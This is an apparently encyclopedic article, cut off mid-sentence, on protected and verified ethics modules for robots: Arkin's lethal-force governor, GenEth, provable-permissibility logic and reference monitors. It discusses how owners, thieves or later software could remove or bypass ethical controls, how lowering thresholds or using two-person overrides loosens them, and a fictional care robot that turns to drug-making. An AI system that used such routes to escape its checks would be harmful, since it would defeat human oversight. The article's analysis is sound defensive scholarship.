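# Protected and Verified Ethics Modules in Robots and Autonomous Systems

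## What it means to separate and protect a robot's ethics

An ethics module is a separate component of a robot's software that checks or chooses the robot's actions by explicit ethical rules. Most robots have no such module, and any safeguards they have are scattered through the rest of the code. Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech are usually credited with the first one, a 2009 ethical governor that could veto an autonomous weapon's use of lethal force (Dennis and Fisher, 2018, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*). Other groups have since built modules for care robots, unmanned aircraft and small laboratory robots, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea to robots that grasp and move objects. Engineers can examine one small component far more closely than a whole robot, and they might also be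 able to lock it so that later changes to other software don't alter the rules. A proposal can achieve one of these benefits without the other.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, describe a fictional failure set in 2084. A healthcare company uses a fleet of humanoid robots to care for the terminally ill. An internal study finds that the robots' lack of empathy is shortening patients' lives (and hurting profits), so the company buys a "deep-empathy" module from a start-up. Its chief robotics officer judges the module harmless and approves it. One of the upgraded robots then cares for a historian with leukaemia, who has at most three months to live and a six-year-old daughter who will almost certainly end up on the streets. The robot finds among his things an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with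 terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The module classifies this as the correct course of action and instructs the robot to do the same.

Nobody in the story intends any harm. The operating system has a few crude rules, the kind that would stop the robot from firing a loaded gun at someone, but none of them stops it from making drugs. To stop the module, a safeguard would have to intercept its instruction before the robot acts on it, have enough information to connect "provide for this family" with a crime, and remain in place after the company installs the next upgrade.

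### Where a module can sit and where its rules come from

A robot's controller usually has several layers. The top layer sets goals (keep the patient in room 12 comfortable). A planner breaks these into tasks (bring the ten o'clock medicine), and the tasks into actions (roll to the cabinet, grip the bottle). The bottom layer consists of the actuators, the motors that move wheels and fingers. Real designs divide the work differently, but they follow much the same order, from goals down to voltages.

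An ethics module can sit at any level of a robot's control software. Arkin's governor sits low, between the behavioural controller and the actuators. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to put theirs, which they call an ethical substrate, in the operating system. Others put the module near the top, where it chooses among plans. No level is obviously right. A module close to the motors can check every movement, whichever program ordered it, but a command to close the gripper by two centimetres does not indicate what is in the bottle the robot is holding. A module close to the goals can use the meaning of each command, but any program with another route to the motors can bypass it. Dennis and Fisher also note that most of the modules in their survey only veto or rank what the rest of the robot proposes. A module that can only veto may keep a robot from doing harm, but it cannot make the robot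 fetch a nurse if no other program proposes it.

Rules can be kept in a separate place only if they are explicit. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions merely have ethical consequences. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, also have features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will.

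Ethics modules aim to make robots explicit ethical agents, though people disagree about what qualifies. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield counts his own robot as explicit because it simulates the consequences of its options and applies rules to them, though he grants that it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. Dennis and Fisher read Moor as requiring explicit agents to be able to justify their choices. The classification also has no bearing on security. The cash machine's withdrawal cap is only implicit ethics, but it may well be harder to bypass than most of the explicit reasoners researchers have built.

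A robot can be given ethical rules in one of two ways, which *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes as top-down and bottom-up. In the top-down approach, someone chooses an ethical theory or code and writes it into the program before the robot goes into service. In the bottom-up approach, a program learns from examples.

GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, is probably the best-known system for robots that learns ethical rules. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) uses the example of a car that can take over from its driver. In one case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 on the duty to stay in lane and −1 on respect for the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The ethicists judge that the car should take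 control, so the program stores the differences between the two actions' scores, +2 for lane-keeping and −2 for autonomy. In another case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicists judge that the car should leave the driver alone. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that agrees with every verdict. The rule it finds from these two cases is that one action is preferable to another if it does better by at least 1 on lane-keeping, or if it does worse by no more than 1 on both lane-keeping and autonomy. After two more cases, the rule has three clauses.

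A learned rule of this sort need not keep changing. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons explain that the learning takes place while they design the software, and that they then encode the finished principle in the robot's program. Engineers can then inspect or lock it as they could a hand-written rule, but the people who influence its content are those who chose the cases it was learned from.

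### Whom the module has to withstand

Calling an ethics module "protected" means little unless we know whom it is protected against. A threat model lists the parties a protection should stop and what each of them can do. For a robot's ethics module, five parties are worth distinguishing.

| Party | What it can do | In the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Other software on the robot | Send wrong commands or false data, through error | A planner that mixes up two patients |
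| Developers of later modules | Add code whose effects they have not thought through | The start-up behind the empathy module |
| The original maker | Write the operating system, issue updates, leave a hidden way in | The robot's manufacturer |
| The owner or operator | Install, configure, switch off, refuse updates | The healthcare company and its robotics officer |
| A thief or intruder | Hold the machine, or reach it over a network, and work on it at leisure | Someone who wants the robot without its scruples |

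The first two parties are mostly careless. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remark that the makers of the empathy module have neither the expertise nor a business reason to build general ethical deliberation into it. The thief acts deliberately. In their second story, a terrorist organisation steals a military robot whose ethical controls sit above the operating system and throws the controls away. The owner falls somewhere in between. In the healthcare story, the robots once had logic-based ethical regulation, which was removed with good intentions because it was expensive.

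Charisi and colleagues observe that the motive for a machine to behave ethically comes from its designers, its users and society's regulators, not from the machine itself. Makers and owners therefore help supply a robot's ethics, but they are also among the parties who might remove them.

Somebody has to write an ethics module, and if nobody can update it, its mistakes are permanent. A phrase like "isolated from developers" can therefore only mean developers other than those who write and update the module. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes legislation to make AI systems obey ethics modules from a central authority. A robot would be unable to drive, for example, unless it had a valid module for traffic rules. Manufacturers would no longer control the rules, but the authority's own programmers could still change them, and so could anyone who got into the authority's computers.

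### Verified, protected, or both

A module is verified when someone has shown mathematically that it satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. It is protected when its construction prevents specified parties or other software from bypassing, altering or removing it.

An ethics module can be verified without being protected. Suppose the care robot has a checker whose only rule is never to hand over a drug that is missing from the patient's chart. Engineers prove that the checker's code follows this rule for every possible chart and drug, but they save the code as an ordinary file that any newly installed program can overwrite. If the empathy module's installer replaces the file, the proof is still correct for the original code, but the robot no longer runs that code.

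Suppose the manufacturer puts the checker on a read-only chip and wires the gripper so that every command must pass through the checker. Nobody examined the code very carefully, and it treats a blank chart as permission to hand over anything. This module is protected but not verified. The protection prevents later developers from bypassing the module, but it also prevents the hospital from repairing it.

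Even with both, the stated property may be the wrong one. Dennis and Fisher note that people can make errors both in expressing their values as rules and in implementing those rules. They also note that rule sets quickly become complicated, as in a fairly simple care-robot study by the Andersons and a colleague that divides the possible choices into 13 regions. "Verified" can also mean different things to different authors. The Andersons call GenEth's principles verified because they passed an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a system's judgements with those of ethicists. Passing is evidence that the rules are good, which a mathematical proof usually cannot provide, but not that a robot's code follows them.

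In computer security, a checker with both properties has long been called a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the recommendations of a panel that advised the US Air Force. Its author, James P. Anderson, has no connection with GenEth. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried that a malicious user could write a program to switch off the operating system's controls. It recommended building the system around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

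The first two requirements amount to protection, and the third makes verification feasible. Anderson showed how easily an existing system fails them. On the HIS 635, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check, even when it was acting for a user. So the system did not always invoke the monitor. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson's general rule was that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. A robot's ethics module has a very similar problem if it depends on a large vision system to identify what is in the bottle.

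Anderson spelled out the concept's limits. It assumes reliable identification of users, adequate physical security and hardware that works. There is also a risk that whoever builds or maintains the system inserts a "trap door", and the panel could suggest only that cleared people write the security functions in a secure environment. Of the five parties, a reference monitor protects well against other software and later developers, but much less well against the maker or a thief who has physical possession of the robot. The Air Force also had an easier problem, because a table can list which files a user may read, whereas whether handing a patient a particular bottle will hurt them depends on facts about the world.

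### Stating the rules and checking them

Many of the proposals write their rules in a deontic logic, a logic with operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the simplest version, standard deontic logic, for exposition. Ob(p) means that p is obligatory. To forbid p is to make its opposite obligatory, Ob(¬p), and p is optional when it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. Among the theorems are these:

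- Ob(p) → ¬Ob(¬p): if p is obligatory, not-p isn't.
- If p logically implies q, then Ob(p) → Ob(q): if giving the medicine implies entering the room, a duty to give it brings a duty to enter.

The logic handles broken duties badly, a problem known as Chisholm's paradox. Suppose the care robot ought to give a dose (g), and it ought to be that if the robot gives the dose, it records it as given (r). If it does not give the dose, it ought not to record it as given. Now suppose the robot misses the dose. Ob(g) and Ob(g → r) imply Ob(r), while ¬g and ¬g → Ob(¬r) imply Ob(¬r). By the first theorem these contradict each other, although a human nurse could follow the instructions without trouble. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that the simple logic is only a first approximation and use richer logics in their own systems.

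In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) insist that a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. This is stricter than blocking only the actions it can prove forbidden, because a robot that runs out of time to find a proof does not act, whereas under the looser policy it would go ahead.

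A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a decision-making program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data. The care robot's beliefs might include "dose due" and "patient allergic to penicillin", its desires "patient medicated", and its intentions the plan it has adopted to achieve that. These terms don't imply that the robot has an inner life. They let engineers state precise properties, such as "the agent never adopts a plan to hand over a drug while it believes the patient is allergic to it". This property concerns only the agent's beliefs, so if the patient's chart is wrong, the agent can satisfy it and still make the patient ill.

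Model checking can prove such properties by exploring every possible run of a finite model. A toy model of the care robot has six states: waiting, holding the right bottle, holding the wrong bottle, right bottle confirmed, right bottle handed over, and wrong bottle handed over. From waiting, the robot may pick up either bottle. A label check then confirms the bottle if it is right and returns the robot to waiting if it is wrong. After confirmation, the robot hands the bottle over and returns to waiting. The model checker starts at "waiting", follows every possible move and marks each state it reaches until it finds no new ones. It marks every state except "wrong bottle handed over", so no run of the model can reach that state, even if the robot repeats the loop forever.

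Adding the empathy module gives the robot one new move, which is to hand over whatever is in its gripper if the patient is distressed. The checker then finds a path from "waiting" to "holding the wrong bottle" to "wrong bottle handed over", and reports it as a counterexample. Ordinary testing might have missed it. Anderson similarly argued that when "tiger teams" try to break into a computer system and fail, its security is still unknown.

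However, the proof holds only for the model, and this model has no state for a mislabeled bottle. Larger models are also harder to verify. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so twenty facts allow more than a million. This is a large part of why people verify a small separate module rather than the whole robot.

The main questions to ask of any ethics module are which actions pass through it, where its inputs come from, what exactly has been proved about it, and who can bypass or change it.

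One example is the Andersons' medication robot, a Nao humanoid that they describe in their Scientific American article. Its ethical principle governs whether and when to remind a patient, and whether to accept a refusal or notify an overseer. The overseer, typically a physician, enters most of the inputs, such as the greatest harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to occur, so a wrong estimate leads to a wrong reminder even if the principle is sound. The article reports a demonstration and offers no proof about the robot's behaviour. The principle is part of the robot's ordinary program and the Andersons describe no barrier around it, so presumably anyone who can reprogram the robot can bypass or change the principle.

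## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Unlike the Andersons' medication robot, Arkin's ethical governor comes with rules about who may change it. He designed it with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and by 2009 they had a prototype running in simulation. It is meant to stop an armed robot from using lethal force where the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid it. The laws of war are international agreements such as the Geneva Conventions, and rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when its forces may fire in a particular operation. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, far less than Arkin had received for any of his earlier defence projects.

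The governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a 2012 account of the project, describe it as largely a "bolt-on component" between the robot's control software and its actuators. The control software proposes a response. If that response is lethal and unethical, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the robot holds its fire. The 2012 version can also substitute an acceptable alternative. The governor evaluates only lethal actions, so it would not stop a robot from blocking an ambulance.

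### One pass through the governor

The governor considers an attack only if the robot is authorised to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a human has accepted responsibility.

An evidence generator then turns sensor data, the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It posts these on a shared store called the evidence blackboard and recomputes them each time the control software proposes an action. The design also assumes that the perception system attaches a degree of certainty to each classification, such as "combatant". Before the mission, someone sets a threshold for each class. If the certainty is below the threshold, the target is not "sufficiently discriminated" and the robot may not fire.

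Next, the governor retrieves its active constraints. Those that encode the laws of war apply to every mission and are kept in long-term memory, while those that encode a particular mission's rules of engagement are kept in short-term memory. Each constraint is a record with seven fields, shown here with an example from the prototype.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
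| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The rule in detail | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Classification | The principle behind the rule, such as proportionality, used for sorting | (none given) |
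| Logical form | The condition the software tests | Target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark |

The governor uses the words "prohibition" and "obligation" only to identify which list a constraint belongs to. The logical forms contain no deontic operators, because Arkin and colleagues considered the laws of war and rules of engagement explicit enough for ordinary logic.

The governor tests the prohibitions first. Each one describes a situation in which firing is forbidden, so all of them must come out false. It then tests the obligations, at least one of which must come out true. Let D mean that the target is sufficiently discriminated, F₁ to Fₘ the active prohibitions, and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations. The robot may fire only if the attack is proportionate and this formula is true:

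D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

The obligation test makes the governor stricter than a filter that only blocks war crimes. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission is not enough and that a robot should use lethal force only when its mission rules require it. Under this test, a robot with no obligations in memory cannot fire.

Missing information about a target leads to restraint, but missing information about its surroundings can lead to an unlawful attack. If the evidence generator fails to report that a target is an enemy convoy, the obligation to attack convoys comes out false and the robot does not fire. If it reports the convoy but not the hospital next to it, the prohibition on attacking hospitals presumably comes out false, and the attack can go ahead.

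When an attack fails either test, the governor sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the control software and the weapons. It also sends the robot's planner the constraint responsible, so that the robot or a human commander can replan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

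If an attack passes both tests, a collateral damage estimator looks for an acceptable way to carry it out. It starts with the most effective weapon and goes through every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition, estimates the deaths and structural damage from each of the others, and keeps the position with the least. It then compares the damage with the target's military necessity, a number from 1 (low) to 5 (high) that a human assigns. Arkin's team stressed that the prototype's values were purely hypothetical:

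| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the damage is too high, the estimator tries the next weapon down. If no weapon passes, the permitter blocks the attack. Otherwise, it allows the attack with the chosen weapon and release position. The published algorithm stops at the first weapon that passes. It minimises harm across that weapon's release positions but does not check whether a weaker weapon would harm fewer people.

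### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route over two kill zones. The team set its control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that any restraint had to come from the governor. The targets, small groups of soldiers and vehicles, had a military necessity of 2.

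In the first scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the control software orders an attack. The evidence generator asserts that the target is discriminated, is in the kill zone, is a gathering of soldiers and is near a cultural landmark. The last assertion triggers the cultural-property prohibition, so the permitter suppresses the attack and the governor reports the reason. The team based the scenario loosely on a 2006 news story about the US military declining to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor's output matched the human commanders' decision, but someone had already specified that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

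In the second scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy's position, and a rule of engagement obliges the robot to attack enemy convoys, so the estimator begins its search. It selects a GBU-12 bomb. From some release positions, the bomb would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid outright. Damage to the apartment building would exceed what the table allows. The estimator finds a position that spares both buildings but might kill whoever is in the taxi. The table allows low collateral damage at necessity 2, so the permitter approves the attack.

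The team's invented weapon statistics make this result less reassuring. They give the GBU-12 bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and a noncombatant damage radius of 2,000 feet, and the Hellfire missile a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. A Hellfire might well have spared the taxi, but the search stops before considering it because the bomb has already passed the algorithm's checks. Arkin and colleagues base the search on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to deliberately reduce civilian casualties as far as possible. People can disagree about how much military effectiveness an attacker should give up to save a life, but under this algorithm the attacker gives up none as long as the damage stays within the table's limits.

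### The assumption about targets

The evidence for the governor consists of demonstrations like these, in scenarios the designers chose. The team offered no formal proof that its code suppresses every attack the constraints forbid. Arkin and colleagues describe their research as "proof of concept only" and say that deploying such a system would require verification, validation and testing. It might be feasible to prove the constraint tests correct, since they amount to checking two lists of formulas, but the proof would cover only the step from the assertions to the verdict.

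Producing true assertions is the harder step. Dennis and Fisher note that the case studies supply the relevant information in advance, so the aircraft does not have to work out from a video image that the people in the cemetery are soldiers. Arkin's team described accurate target discrimination as a major assumption of the research and acknowledged in the 2012 account that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

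Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons to think that robots could eventually do better than soldiers:

- They need not protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when they are unsure.
- They may have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls.
- They have no anger or fear to cloud their judgement.
- They need not force new information to fit what they already expect, as people under stress do. Arkin believes that this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
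- They can combine information from many sources faster than people can.
- They could report violations by the soldiers around them, which might itself deter some.

He also cites a 2006 US military survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting that human soldiers set a high standard, but only the points about sensors and combining information directly concern whether a robot can tell a combatant from a civilian. Holding fire under uncertainty helps only if the robot estimates its uncertainty accurately. If it misidentifies a civilian as a combatant with 99% confidence, the error can pass even a strict threshold for firing. Arkin himself lists better discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining".

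His other answer is to restrict where such robots fight. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview by Weng (2017), he recommends them only for narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, and for high-intensity wars between states. He advises against using them in counter-insurgency, where combatants are presumably harder to tell from civilians. This restriction would exclude the kind of conflict that inspired his cemetery scenario.

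The team also planned for estimates that turn out to be wrong. After an attack, a component called the ethical adaptor compares the actual damage with the governor's prediction. If the excess is above a set limit, the adaptor increases a number that the team calls "guilt", though they add that the robot feels nothing. The increase is

guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β is a weighted total of friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties and damage beyond what the target's necessity allowed, plus an amount that operators can enter. θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. As guilt accumulates, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, but it can still fly reconnaissance. Guilt never decreases during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

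This would limit repeated mistakes, but only after the first victims had died. A death that the governor predicted and accepted, like the possible one in the taxi, would not by itself trigger the adaptor. The factor a is also lower on more important missions, so the same unexpected deaths restrict the robot less. In one simulated mission of medium importance, a was 0.75, so harm that would otherwise have added 40 points added 30.

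### Two keys and an override

The governor's strongest protection applies to the constraints that represent the laws of war, which are stored in long-term memory. Changing them requires two-key permission, an arrangement borrowed from weapons safety that prevents one person from acting alone.

Much of what determines whether the robot fires lies outside that protection. Staff write new rules of engagement for each mission, set the certainty thresholds, assign the military necessity of targets and switch constraints on or off through the active field. A robot that is 70% certain a man is a combatant must hold its fire if the threshold is 90%, but lowering the threshold to 60% lets it go on to the other tests without any change to the laws of war. Likewise, raising a target's military necessity from 2 to 5 makes high collateral damage permissible. It is also unclear whether switching off a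 law-of-war constraint requires both keys.

A companion program, the responsibility advisor, makes people accept these settings explicitly. In the prototype, an operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and chooses from missions that a commander has already approved. The operator then reads each obligation, along with related cases from the news, and accepts it before moving to the next. The operator also reviews any prohibitions that have changed since that training, and finally types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

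The design also allows people to override the governor. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to make the robot fire after a refusal. The operator must first read an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate and check it off. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, including lawyers in the US military and international authorities. One person can immediately stop the robot from firing. Arkin and colleagues generally recommend against overriding a refusal to fire and suggest that it may be wise to leave out this option, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

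The operator override is implemented as an exclusive-or, so it reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot. A civilian then appears, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still in force, it turns that refusal into permission to fire. The two-person rule would presumably prevent this, but only if the software treats "fire" and "stop" as separate commands.

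Of the parties in the threat model, these measures work best against a single operator acting rashly. They do little against two officers who agree to break the rules, though the automatic report may deter them. The governor can stop a faulty planner elsewhere in the robot's software only if every command to the weapons goes through the permitter, and the design includes no mechanism to enforce this. The governor also would not stop a thief, who could discard controls that sit above the operating system. Arkin and colleagues expect that someone may remove the ethical architecture "for whatever reason", and they propose that the system warn the operator of the consequences.

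### Objections to the governor

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher then working in Hong Kong, concludes in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the whole concept is misleading and dangerous. One of his main objections is that Arkin overlooks a fundamental clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants Watt's governor to work because a runaway engine would wreck his property, but an army might be less pleased with a governor that lets an enemy escape.

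Matthias develops the point in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012). Moral rules are supposed to be impartial, he argues, and impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy. The military therefore has a motive to interpret them in its own favour, and it has the opportunity because it writes its rules of engagement in secret. Even if the rules were good, people outside the project could not check that the robot's code follows them, because the code would be secret too. He wants the program to be open to the public and under democratic control, with independent third parties building the moral modules.

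Arkin argues that the interests overlap more than this suggests. He told Communications of the ACM that the military trains its troops to obey the laws of war because it worries about war-crimes charges, the morale of its soldiers and hostility among local people. These concerns give an army some motive to install a governor, but much less assurance about the thresholds and necessity levels it would choose. Nothing in the design lets an outsider inspect those settings.

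Matthias also argues that rules of engagement contradict themselves. His example is a set of rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets. On Matthias's reading, the second rule covers civilian airliners as well. The governor handles this contradiction reasonably, because a single true prohibition blocks an attack no matter how many obligations are true. If the robot has both rules and recognises the aircraft as civilian, it will not fire. It could still attack an airliner if whoever translates the rules leaves out the prohibition, or if the sensors mistake the airliner for a bomber.

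The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that someone must be responsible for any war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what an autonomous robot did. Arkin and colleagues reply that the responsibility advisor makes responsibility explicit before the mission starts. They also respond to earlier work by Matthias on the "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. Their ethical components use explicit rules that people can inspect and that do not change through learning during a mission.

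This reply works fairly well for errors in the rules. An operator who approved an obligation to attack convoys has little basis for objecting when the robot attacks one. But if the robot mistakes a line of buses for a convoy, the operator's typed name shows only that someone agreed to take the blame. The restriction on learning covers only the ethical components, so it does not apply to the perception system, which is probably the part most likely to fail in unforeseen ways.

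As of 2017, no armed force was known to have fielded the governor. Arkin told Weng that the system "was not intended to be fielded" and that the project had ended around 2010, though he hoped others would use its core ideas. The Defense Department had given him little or no feedback. Even *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which finds Arkin's moral case for autonomous weapons compelling, advises readers not to dwell on the architecture, parts of which it considers already dated.

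### A governor for patients and carers

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for healthcare. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, a condition called facial masking. Their carers may misread a blank expression as indifference or hostility, which damages the relationship. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin propose a robot that observes patient and carer together and steps in when either person's dignity is threatened.

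The evidence generator and blackboard remain, but the robot now needs to do more than permit or block an action. Shim and Arkin therefore replace the constraints with if-then rules, each with an extra field that triggers a response. They drew six rules from clinical manuals. Four are prohibitions, which apply when the patient yells, uses foul language, interrupts or becomes withdrawn. The other two are obligations to stay until the end of the session and to keep both people safe.

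For the yelling rule, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes. If the patient's voice later stays above that average by a set margin for long enough, the rule applies. The robot might turn its head towards the patient and say "Let's calm down now." When several rules apply at once, the robot follows a priority order with safety first. It also records recent interventions so that it can avoid repeating ones that did not work.

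This governor can start an action of its own, which the military version could not. However, it cannot block the behavior it responds to. For example, it can ask a patient to stop shouting but cannot make them stop. Shim and Arkin also describe no counterpart to the two-key rule.

The rules also fit the project's aim poorly. The project responds to a concern that carers will stigmatise patients, but five of the six rules apply only to the patient's conduct. A carer who belittled a patient in a calm voice would trigger none of them. The patient's obligation to stay in the room also seems questionable, since leaving may be the most dignified choice a patient has. A Parkinson's expert who reviewed the rules warned that the interventions must not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised them. By 2017, Arkin was describing a system that would respond to yelling by either person.

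The evidence is again preliminary. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, reports that the team put the system on a humanoid robot, recorded simulated interventions and showed the videos to people aged 60 or older, who judged whether the robot's responses were appropriate. Arkin said in 2017 that tests with Parkinson's patients were still to come. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers*, the team also planned to add physiological data, because the robot's interventions depend on how well it detects what the patient and caregiver are feeling.

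## An ethics layer inside the robot's operating system

Arkin's team demonstrated its governor but did not prove anything about it. In 2006, three years before that prototype, Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State had proposed a method under which a robot may perform only provably permissible actions. The robot must also perform every relevant obligatory action, unless obligations tie or conflict. A module that can only veto actions could not meet this second requirement.

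### Proof before action

People first choose an ethical code, which engineers translate into formulas. The engineers add two more sets of formulas: general truths (if moment A is later than B, and B is later than C, then A is later than C) and facts about the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then reasons from all three sets. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories and suggest that a hospital could blend them, with a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and strict duties for mercy killing. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its action and people work through the case with an interactive reasoning program.

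They want proofs because tests are weak evidence. Software can perform well in many cases and still fail in the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its premises.

Their worked example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support. Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. Robot 1 could end life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and robot 2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. In the best outcome, neither robot does so. The group asked, for each of four candidate codes, whether the best outcome provably follows:

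| Code | Robot 1's obligation | Robot 2's obligation | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| O | None | Do not delay the drug | No |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay the drug | Yes |

Code O fails although it requires nothing bad. It has no rule for robot 1, so the prover cannot rule out that robot 1 ends life support.

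The proof for O* depends on the assumption that the robots fulfil their obligations. The proof is therefore a good reason to choose O* over the other three codes, but it does not show that the robots' software will follow O*. A badly designed new module or a thief who deletes the code could make the assumption false.

### From the application level to the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord address this gap in their 2015 chapter, arguing that any ethical control above the operating system is dangerously brittle because people can remove it, as happens in both the care-robot and stolen-robot stories. The crude rules left in the care robot's operating system would not even stop it from selling methamphetamine to recovering addicts in the company's own care.

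Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare removable ethical controls in robots to the speed limiters in many cars. Owners can disable a limiter without making the car harder to drive, and instructions are available online. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect people to see far more value in removing a military robot's ethical controls than in driving fast.

Their remedy is the Ethical Substrate Requirement. Every robot operating system must include an ethical substrate between the low-level sensors and actuators and any higher-level cognitive system, even if the higher-level system has ethical controls of its own. The substrate has two duties:

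- It must approve every plan and action before the robot carries it out.
- Ideally, it must also certify that no change to the robot's software, whether someone adds, deletes or updates a module, violates a set of minimal ethical conditions.

Arkin's governor does not perform the second duty, since it examines each attack but not the software that proposes attacks. The idea for the ethics layer came partly from ordinary operating systems, whose security mechanisms apply to every application, and partly from the formal verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel.

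Putting ethics in the operating system helps most against the developers of later modules. If the operating system controls all access to the motors, an empathy module from a start-up cannot bypass it. This helps less against a thief, since someone who holds the robot may be able to replace the whole operating system. The speed-limiter comparison also suggests that the robot should stop working properly when someone removes its ethics. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* comes close to this by treating each ethics module like a device driver, such as the small program a computer needs to use its printer.

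### Checking the modules together

To approve a module, the substrate needs a description of it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give each module M four sets of statements:

- M_OB, what the module declares obligatory
- M_OP, what it declares optional
- M_IM, what it declares forbidden (the letters stand for "impermissible")
- KB_M, a knowledge base describing what the module knows and can do

The robot has its own knowledge base, KB_Robot, and its own three lists, R_OB, R_OP and R_IM. A module can work in any way internally, whether it uses a neural network or chooses at random, as long as it comes with the four sets.

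The simplest check takes one module at a time. It asks whether a contradiction, written ⊥, follows from the module's statements and the robot's general knowledge:

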